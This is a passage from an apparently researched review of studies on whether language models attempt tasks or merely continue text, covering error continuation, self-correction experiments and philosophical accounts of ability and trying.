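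The second row of the table seems to conflict with Karan and Du's results, probably because of differences in answer length. PaLM-2's short, direct answers tend to have higher total probability than its worked solutions. But Qwen2.5-Math already wrote solutions averaging about 600 tokens, so sharpening was mostly a choice among worked solutions.

The continuation reading explains why the reasoning was hidden. Many documents give only a short answer after "Q:" and "A:", so a short answer is likely even when the model can't work it out in one step. A first word like "We" makes a worked solution more likely, and the written steps then help the model calculate. The attempt reading explains this less easily, because a model trying to get the price right would have reason to use the method that works, though it might not be able to identify that method. Wang and Zhou suggest that models answer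 directly because their training text contains mostly easy questions.

### How much of the success belongs to the sampler?

These results are good evidence of latent capability. Tests that pick the one working function out of 200 add only about 7.6 bits of information that the model didn't use (the base-2 logarithm of 200). A program that typed tokens at random would almost never write a working function for the tests to pick. Temperature, sharpening and answer confidence add even less outside information, because they use only the model's own probabilities.

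It is harder to say that the model attempted the task, because in each case people chose the rule that selected the better answer, and the model's probabilities stayed the same. One could object that every language model needs some rule for picking tokens. A chess program also scores the possible moves and then follows a rule that picks the highest-scoring one, and we still say it plays to win.

Choosing a chess program's highest-scoring move favours winning in every position because the scores estimate the chance of winning. A base model's probabilities instead estimate what people would write, so choosing the most probable continuation favours correct answers only where they are common. The results therefore support the view that the model has a latent capability but isn't attempting the task. They don't rule out an attempt, since a person who tried to solve a hard problem many times would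 also mostly fail.

A base model can sometimes do better than the authors it learned from. Its average performance at temperature one can't exceed theirs when all the authors face the same questions and are equally likely to answer them. A low temperature can remove mistakes that differ from author to author, but it reinforces mistakes that most authors share. To avoid shared mistakes, a user needs a prompt that suggests a better source or some way of checking the answers.

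## Does error continuation persist in larger and post-trained models?

Larger and post-trained models also make more errors after text that contains errors. The effect is small in some of the strongest models, and in one model family it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

If models trained to solve problems also repeat errors from their prompts, then repeating errors isn't enough to show that a model is only continuing a document. This affects how we should interpret the Codex experiment, in which buggy examples lowered the larger versions' performance more.

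### Keeping a running total for a hundred turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a long but very simple task. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If the total was 57 and the next word was "doubt", worth −64, the right reply was −7.

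The main tests used post-trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A constant accuracy of 95% per turn would be enough to explain that, since 0.95 to the power 15 is 0.46, but accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

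To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. They report that self-conditioning increases with model size. As with Codex, some of that increase is unavoidable, because a nearly perfect model has more accuracy to lose.

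When Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for success rather than continue the text, or that it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning never referred to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the effect of the errors by ignoring those answers. It is unclear how the accuracy measure treated this, because a model that recalculates the true total hasn't added the right number to the earlier, wrong total. Removing old turns from the prompt also helped models that weren't in thinking mode.

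Step-by-step reasoning alone did not stop Gemma 3 models from getting worse as errors in the history increased. The models also stopped writing out their reasoning if their earlier replies contained none, although the prompt told them to think step by step. Here a post-trained model followed the pattern of the earlier text instead of the instruction, as one would expect a base model to do.

### Wrong drafts

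Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models trained to reason before answering, on eight tasks in maths, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. They chose problems that strong open models solved on some attempts but not others, and used the failed solutions as drafts. They gave each model one or two of these drafts and told it to check each one before writing its own solution.

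The table gives percentages of correct answers on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a maths contest, and on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In the "labelled" columns, the prompt said repeatedly that the draft's answer was incorrect.

| Model | HMMT, no draft | One wrong draft | Labelled wrong | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
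| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the maths contests. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little or nothing, but the researchers tested them only on maths, with drafts from weaker models. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the problems, so harder ones might have shown a larger effect. The researchers also used only 10 to 21 problems from each contest.

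The prompt caused part of GPT-OSS-20B's large drop. Without the instruction to check the draft, the model scored 42.3% on the HMMT problems instead of 20.5%, so more than half of the loss depended on that instruction. Removing it changed the HMMT scores of the other five models tested this way by only a few points.

In the Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues also measured how closely a new solution resembled the draft. They wrote each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is ((1 + 2) × 3) × 4, which makes 36. Changing one sign gives ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4, which is correct. The solution (2 + 4) × (1 + 3) is also correct but much further from the draft. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it than those they wrote without a draft, even when the prompt labelled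 the draft as wrong.

As the example shows, staying close to a wrong draft can be a good way to find the right answer. The researchers also invited the models to reuse sound ideas, although the resemblance remained without that invitation. The resemblance therefore shows that drafts influence the models' search, but only the lower scores show that this influence is harmful.

Cheng and colleagues stress that labelling the draft didn't restore full performance, but it did recover most of the loss in several cases, including nine tenths of GPT-OSS-20B's loss on the Game of 24. Strangely, GPT-OSS-120B did worse on the maths problems with the label than without it.

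Wrong answers may do more damage when the prompt gives no hint of an error. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put unchallenged wrong answers into conversations, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and report that performance fell by 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on coding problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost at most five points on any of the maths contests when it was given one wrong draft and told to check it. The problems were different, so the instruction may not fully explain the smaller loss.

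### Recovering from a planted error

Some models do correct errors in their own reasoning, even without a prompt to look for them. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let seven models write the first 100 tokens of a maths solution. Another model then planted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the first model continued as if it had written the error itself. The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the models solved:

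| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times the normal rate, and the planted error changed it to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued with the wrong rate, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 and recalculated. Unlike QwQ and R1, Llama was not trained as a reasoning model, but it recovered on more than 40% of the problems.

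QwQ's recovery depended on the style of the text. Its GSM8K score fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when it continued a solution another model had begun. Silver and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning tied QwQ's ability to correct errors to its own writing style. R1 recovered almost equally well in both cases.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that how often an error leads to a wrong answer depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The planted error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, the model usually continued with correct reasoning and didn't mention the error. A Qwen model of similar size, trained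 to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, carried errors forward less often.

These GSM8K results are almost the opposite of those from Silver and colleagues, in which a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, solved only 12.1% of problems after a planted error. It solved 90.8% without an error, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap, but the kind of error may. Changing one number in a step can leave the result of that step correct, and the model can then simply use the result. It is harder to recover from an error that changes a fact from the problem and everything calculated from it. Estimates of how well models recover therefore depend heavily on how researchers plant the errors.

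Where the error appears also matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and tested 14 open models not trained as reasoning models. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error and 28% when the error was in its own reply, its blind spot would be 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The models' average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often make corrections that they didn't make unprompted.

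Errors that models make themselves are harder for them to fix. When Tsui moved such errors to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four instruction-trained models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the error was pointed out. Many errors may therefore go uncorrected because the models are unable to fix them.

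### Learning to correct from next-token prediction

Models can learn to correct errors without reinforcement learning. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models by next-token prediction on artificial school maths problems. Some of the training solutions included a wrong step followed immediately by its correction. Models trained on these solutions learned to correct their own mistakes and were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Up to a point, more errors in the training text made them more accurate.

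The models seldom wrote errors, even when about half of the steps in the training text had an error inserted. The continuation reading can explain this if the models were sampled at a low temperature, which would remove most errors because the wrong steps differ from one another and the right step is usually the most probable. This happened with the chess models trained on weak players. At temperature one, a perfect predictor would instead write errors as often as its training text contains them.

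Text that makes a mistake and then corrects it is probably rare on the web, since people who notice a mistake in an article usually delete it, but some does exist. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, planted errors in worked reasoning and tested OLMo-2 base models at different stages of pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter model could correct errors after 4 trillion tokens, and this ability improved steadily with more pretraining. So a base model doesn't always continue an error. A supporter of the continuation reading can answer that some documents contain corrections, which a better predictor will predict better.

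Teaching models to correct errors after pretraining has had mixed results. Ye and colleagues found that light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model's weights, didn't help models that had learned from error-free text. Full fine-tuning on enough corrected errors did. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports another failure. But Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76% with light fine-tuning on only 5,306 examples. Light fine-tuning may have worked there because Tsui's models had already seen corrections in ordinary text, whereas Ye and colleagues' models had never seen one.

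### Why would a model trained to solve problems repeat errors?

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 continue their errors because of a habit that remains from pretraining. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 isn't prime, then supported the answer by claiming that it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it recognised that 13 isn't a factor. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. These figures may be too high, because all the claims were false and a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. But even if the true figures are half as high, the models often wrote false claims to fit an earlier answer when they had the information to reject them.

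QwQ and Gemma 3 also fit this explanation, since both followed the style of the preceding text. Tsui's results suggest that post-training can make models more likely to continue errors. Instruction training usually works by next-token prediction too, and Tsui found that typical examples in several instruction datasets contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction. A model trained on them would learn that an assistant's reply normally continues without a correction. Reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Nam and colleagues found that it helped models resist wrong answers in the conversation only when the training prompts included such answers.

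Another possibility is that any text in the prompt affects a model's computation, whatever the model was trained to do. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that even irrelevant text makes reasoning models reason more briefly and assign more confidence to the same reasoning. People have a similar weakness, called anchoring, in which a number they know to be irrelevant still influences their estimates. Such an influence on models could explain why drafts labelled as wrong still do harm, and why planted errors do more damage on hard tasks, where the model is less likely to reach the answer without the written steps. It can't be the whole explanation, because Sinha and colleagues kept the length and format of the history fixed and accuracy still fell as the errors increased.

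Relying on the prompt can also be a good policy. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems alone and receives drafts that are right 80% of the time. It would do better overall by copying every draft, but copying would earn it a zero on a test with only wrong drafts. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved performance. When they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after detecting an error, it did better with wrong drafts but worse with correct ones.

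Two newer studies found similar drawbacks to discarding the context. *AhaPro* (2026) tested Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max on picture puzzles. Deleting their earlier reasoning made them keep a wrong answer less often, by 32 and 39 percentage points, but also made them miss more of the puzzles they had answered correctly. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that agents repeat a failed action most often when researchers delete the record of the failure.

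Reasonable trust explains why a warning helps, but not why the drafts often remain harmful after the prompt says they are wrong. It also doesn't explain the running total well, because a history of wrong sums is no reason to add the next number incorrectly. The evidence is best explained by a mixture in which models rely on context because it is usually useful, but can't fully stop when it isn't. Pretraining probably contributes, but these experiments can't show how much, because nearly all of them tested only post-trained models.

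### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have planted the same errors in prompts for a base model and its post-trained version. The comparison between Qwen3 with and without thinking comes close, but it uses only post-trained models. Essential AI's experiment covers base models but doesn't test the effect of post-training.

In the flipped-label experiments, the instruction-trained Flan-PaLM followed reversed labels less than its base model, PaLM, did. But following consistently reversed labels isn't an error in the way that a wrong sum is.

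A better experiment would give the running-total task, as plain text, to a base model and to each later version of it, and measure how much accuracy each loses, relative to its accuracy with an error-free history, as errors increase. If error continuation is mainly a remnant of pretraining, the base model should lose the most. If it is mainly a general effect of context on computation, the versions should lose similar amounts. Adding a truthful warning that many earlier totals are wrong would help test the role of trust.

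## By what test would a base model's output count as an attempt?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that an output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at that task. They suggest checking this by changing the prompt. By this standard, the buggy functions that Codex wrote after buggy examples look more like continuations of a file than attempts at correct code. However, a model that is trying can still fail the check because it is confused or unable to do the task.

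### Ability and trying

Philosophers have often explained ability in terms of trying. On the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds the idea in David Hume and calls it the most prominent theory of its kind. The analysis explains why an exam paper full of failed attempts is good evidence that a student can't do algebra, while a blank paper is poor evidence if the student walked out.

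It is less clear what trying would be in a network that outputs probabilities. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, explains that early versions of the conditional analysis used "choose" and later ones switched to "try" because it assumes less about how people act. But even trying usually means intentionally doing whatever one takes to be needed. Kittle points out that we also ascribe abilities to things with no mind, such as a particle detector, which may be able to detect the Higgs boson but can't try to.

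*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024) suggests that in some of these cases a person does the trying. An elevator that can carry 3,000 pounds will do so if someone tries to make it. Similarly, "Codex can write this function" might mean that Codex will write it if a user tries to get it to. That is close to what developers look for in elicitation, and it doesn't require Codex to try anything. But a user could also succeed by pasting the finished function into the prompt and asking for a copy, which wouldn't show that Codex can program. Harding and Sharadin treat what people can do with a model as a separate question, and look for something in the model's own behaviour to play the role of trying.

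Luck also complicates the analysis. Mandelkern argues that a five-year-old who throws a dart wildly and hits the bullseye was able to hit it on that throw, but accepts that one lucky hit doesn't show a general ability to hit bullseyes. The same distinction applies when Codex gets a function right once in 200 samples. Harding and Sharadin are interested in general abilities, so they require reliable success.

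### Harding and Sharadin's test

Harding and Sharadin hold that a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. They call such outputs cases of "trying", but say that nothing depends on the word.

They think most researchers use a simpler definition, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. They imagine Kevin, who seems to separate Ming vases from forgeries but is really separating vases in good condition from vases in bad condition. If the forgeries all happen to be in bad condition, Kevin gets every vase right without being able to detect forgeries. A model that has memorised the answers to a test is in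 a similar position.

To check what an output was directed at, a tester changes the prompt. The output should change when the prompt changes in a way that is relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with three prompts to which a model might answer 57. The table shows what one would expect from a model that adds correctly and follows instructions:

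| Prompt | If 23 becomes 24 | If "+" becomes "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | Changes to 58 | Stays at 57 |
| The same question, after an instruction to answer 57 to everything | Stays at 57 | Stays at 57 |
| The same question, after an instruction to answer everything with a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably changes | Probably changes |

Only the answer to the plain question counts as an attempt at addition. A tester can check rival explanations the same way. For example, if the model is repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number should change the answer.

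A wrong answer can still count as an attempt, so it can be hard to tell whether a base model has failed at a task or continued the errors in a document. Given the homework page by the child who always forgets to carry, a model answers 75 to 47 + 38. It would answer 76 if 47 became 48, and still 75 if the word "plus" replaced the sign, so the answer looks like a failed attempt at addition. But if correcting the child's earlier sums changes the answer to 85, the model could do the addition and was continuing the child's mistakes. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers have to look for changes to the prompt where rival explanations predict different outputs. The test therefore depends on the tester thinking of the right explanations to compare.

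Their protocol for measuring a capability has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as success at the task and write many questions.
2. Collect the model's outputs under several sets of background conditions.
3. Apply a test chosen in advance to each output, and discard those that were not directed at the task.
4. Conclude that the model is able to do the task if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, and otherwise that it is not.

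Suppose a base model is given 100 questions. It responds to 40 by writing more questions, and it answers 48 of the other 60 correctly. An ordinary test would score it at 48%, while the protocol, which excludes the 40, would score it at 80%.

### Trying more often or succeeding more often

Ignoring accidental successes, a model's chance of success is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Harding and Sharadin suggest that few-shot examples raise the first chance by getting a model to try the task instead of doing something else, and that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before the answer, raises the second. They also argue that training on human ratings mostly changes which tasks a model tries, which would explain why users can still get harmful text from a trained model with an unusual prompt.

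These effects are harder to separate in base models. Few-shot examples can also teach a large model a new rule, such as which arbitrary number stands for a bad review, and so make it more likely to succeed when it tries. Written reasoning may also affect whether a base model tries. PaLM-2's short wrong answer about the price of 16 glasses may have been a failed attempt at the calculation or only the kind of answer that usually follows "A:", and a worked solution would help in either case.

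### Applying the test to buggy code

Harding and Sharadin don't discuss buggy code, so this application of their test to the Codex experiment is the report's own. The task was to write the function described in a docstring. Changing the docstring would be relevant to that task, but replacing correct solutions to three other problems with buggy ones is not, because the docstring still describes the same function.

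Codex solved fewer problems when the prompt contained buggy solutions. This is better explained by the model continuing the file at its existing quality than by it trying to write correct code. Changing the docstring wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since even a careless programmer would write a different function if the description changed.

When the code in the prompt is clean, a model that aims at correct code and one that only continues the file should write nearly the same output. In the earlier example of careful and careless programmers, an ideal predictor writes a bug about 7% of the time after three clean functions and 40% of the time after three buggy ones. Suppose a model aiming at correct code writes a bug 5% of the time in both cases. The predictor is then only 1.4 times as likely as that model to write a bug after clean functions, but eight times as likely after buggy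 ones. A high score on a test with clean prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model was aiming at correct code.

The conclusion about Codex applies to its outputs as a group. Codex still solved some problems when the prompt contained buggy examples, and each of those solutions could pass as an attempt. But careless programmers also write many correct functions, so a model that only continued the file at its existing quality would solve some problems too. To tell which explanation is better, we need to compare success rates across many prompts, not only check individual outputs.

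A bug inside the function that the model has to complete, by contrast, is relevant, because the rest of the code has to make up for it. A model aiming at a working function should therefore change its output. In most of the failures that Dinh and colleagues examined, CodeGen instead wrote the same code it would have written after a correct opening, so these outputs fail the test. However, a programmer who was trying hard but overlooked a minus sign would fail in the same way, which means the behavioural test can't distinguish failing to notice something from not trying.

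### How strict should the test be?

If the test required identical output after every irrelevant change to the prompt, sampled text would almost always fail. At temperature one, a model can write a different function each time it gets the same prompt, and several of them may be correct. At temperature zero, repeated runs should give the same text, but a slight rewording of the prompt could reverse the order of two tokens with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and so change the output.

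A better test would compare success rates over many samples with each prompt. If a model's true success rate is 50% with both prompts, the rates measured from 100 samples of each will typically differ by about 7 points by chance (one standard deviation). A smaller drop after an irrelevant change to the prompt would be no evidence that the model wasn't trying.

Irrelevant context affects people's estimates too, as anchoring shows, but we don't conclude that they weren't trying to be accurate. Models trained to solve problems also do worse after reading wrong drafts. If any effect of irrelevant text ruled out an attempt, very little would count as one.

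Harding and Sharadin's more general standard avoids this problem because it depends on which explanation of the output is best. Suppose someone's estimate of a mountain's height rises slightly after they see a large number, but changes a great deal when the question is about another mountain. The best explanation of their answer is still that they were trying to estimate the height. Perhaps Codex was likewise trying to write correct code, and the buggy examples distracted it. Testing Codex with correct but equally strange examples, which the experiment did not include, would help decide between the two explanations.

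For Harding and Sharadin, which changes are relevant depends on the task the tester has chosen. A change is relevant if it alters the question, such as the numbers to be added, and irrelevant if it alters only the text around it. They admit that this distinction doesn't work for every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text may be relevant.

The test can show whether an output was directed at a particular task only after the tester specifies the task. That choice matters especially for base models, because users often convey the task through the earlier text. When the label on every example review in a prompt was reversed, PaLM often reversed its answers too. PaLM passes the test if the task was to follow the examples, since the reversed labels were relevant to that, but fails if the task was to judge the reviews correctly, since the labels were then irrelevant.

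Harding and Sharadin count only changes that the model could encounter where people will use it. If a company uses a code model only in well-kept files, buggy files don't count, and the model might qualify as able to write correct code in that setting even if it would continue bugs elsewhere. This is a sensible way to decide whether the company can rely on the model, but it doesn't establish whether the model would aim at correct code in general.

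### Could discarding outputs hide every failure?

If a tester could call any wrong answer a non-attempt, every model would get a perfect score. A model with 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones would score 30 out of 30, and no result could count against the claim that it was capable.

As safeguards, Harding and Sharadin require testers to choose the test for attempts in advance and allow an output to pass it without being correct, so some failures should remain in the score. They say results are less reliable when the model tries on fewer questions, and warn against claims about ability when it tries on only a narrow range of them. In those cases, they suggest looking at the model's internal states as well as its outputs. They also recommend reporting how often a model tries, since this matters for how it behaves in practice.

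These safeguards prevent the obvious abuse, but a tester can still mistake inability for a lack of trying. Suppose a model can multiply small numbers but produces nearly random digits for large ones. Rewording a question about large numbers will change those digits, so the tester will discard the answer as a non-attempt. The remaining questions are mostly easy ones that the model gets right, so the tester may conclude that it can multiply numbers of any size.

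Testers could guard against this by reporting how many outputs they discarded at each level of difficulty. If the model was writing more exercises instead of answering, the discarded outputs should include many responses to easy questions. If nearly all of them were responses to hard questions, it is more likely that the model couldn't answer.

### What if the model cannot try?

The conditional analysis has a well-known problem with people who are unable to try. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red candy. If they tried to take a piece, they would succeed, so the analysis implies that they are able to take one. But their aversion prevents them from trying, so they seem unable to. Roderick Chisholm raised a similar objection. Some philosophers have replaced the conditional with a disposition to act when one tries, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in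 *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach shares some of the older one's problems.

Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case for language models. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we would probably want to say that the training had removed the ability. They aren't sure that such a model would succeed if it tried, because their notion of trying is so thin.

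If the strongest form of the continuation reading is right, base models never try to do anything except continue text. A tester following the protocol would then have to discard all their outputs, even on tasks where they reliably succeed, and couldn't tell a model that programs well from one that programs badly.

Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which Mandelkern and two colleagues had proposed for people. On this version, someone is able to do a thing if some action is practically available to them such that, if they tried it, they would do the thing. The action they try can differ from the thing they end up doing. Mandelkern gives the example of an elevator with the wires for the second and third floors crossed. Someone who tries to go to the second floor will end up on the third, but they are still able to reach the second floor, because they would get there by trying to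 go to the third.

Kittle argues that the repair fails. Someone who doesn't know they have a phobia of red candy could decide in favour of taking a piece even though they couldn't try to. The action would count as available, so the analysis would again give the wrong answer. Kittle argues that looking for a better account of availability leads to a dilemma. In these theories, trying is just acting under another description. A correct account of what someone is able to try would then already be an account of what they are able to do, and the conditional would be unnecessary.

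Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to write text that counts as doing it. This avoids the circularity, since the probability of a text is not itself an ability. But it leaves open how likely the text has to be, which matters for a model that writes a correct function only once in 200 samples.

The repair would also separate ability from attempts in base models. One action available to a good code model is to continue a careful programmer's file, and by doing so it would usually write correct code. The model would therefore be able to write correct code even if it never aimed at correctness.

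But the repair also lets back in the coincidences that Harding and Sharadin wanted to exclude. If every prompt contains the answer and an instruction to repeat it, a model that tries to repeat the answer will reliably give the correct sum. It would count as able to add, although it was only copying. To exclude this case while allowing the careful programmer's file, we would need a further condition, such as requiring the model to work out the answer itself.

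### Does the model try, or the author it simulates?

One could reject the question by arguing that nothing in a base model tries to do anything. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 "does not seem to have goals or preferences beyond completing text". On this view, calling an output an attempt is only a convenient way to describe a pattern. The behavioural test can't refute this, because it measures only patterns. Harding and Sharadin don't need to refute it, since they take no position on whether language models are agents.

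The simulated author might instead be the one that tries. The pseudonymous writer janus, in *Simulators* (2022), compares a base model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern people with opposite goals, and we don't attribute those goals to the laws. Similarly, a model can write a story in which two characters work against each other, or a villain's plan fails, without wanting any character to succeed or fail.

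In that essay, janus also argues against saying that a base model wants to predict text. An agent with that goal should try to make prediction easier, for example by writing text that is unusually easy to continue. Pretraining gives a model no reason to do this, because the text it predicts already exists and its output doesn't affect what comes next. If a base model did so anyway, that would be evidence that it has a goal of its own.

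*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates on a small scale how a model can simulate authors. Andreas generated an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one of three kinds of author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including any contradictions. Andreas then trained a small network to predict the text without labeling the articles by author.

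About a third of the articles the network generated matched each kind of author. A probe on its internal state halfway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for authors who held the first set of beliefs, 89% of the articles it generated were consistent with those beliefs. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another, but it can act like an author with consistent beliefs.

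The result of the behavioural test depends on which task we choose. If the task is to write true statements, the network fails, because earlier statements change what it writes without changing what is true. If the task is to write what the document's author believes, those statements are relevant and the network may pass. But passing wouldn't show whether the author or the network was trying, since the text would be the same either way.

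A third view is that trying is just a pattern that helps us predict behaviour. Harding and Sharadin find it tempting to see their standard as a step towards this view, which they associate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a model is trying to multiply if describing it that way predicts its outputs better than other descriptions do, whatever is happening inside it.

On this view, the right description depends on which outputs we want to predict. "The model is trying to multiply" predicts the output well when the document is a worked solution to 347 × 28, but badly when it is the homework of a child who forgets to carry. "The model is continuing the document" fits both cases, but to predict the next digits from it, we also have to work out the product, or the answer the child would give.
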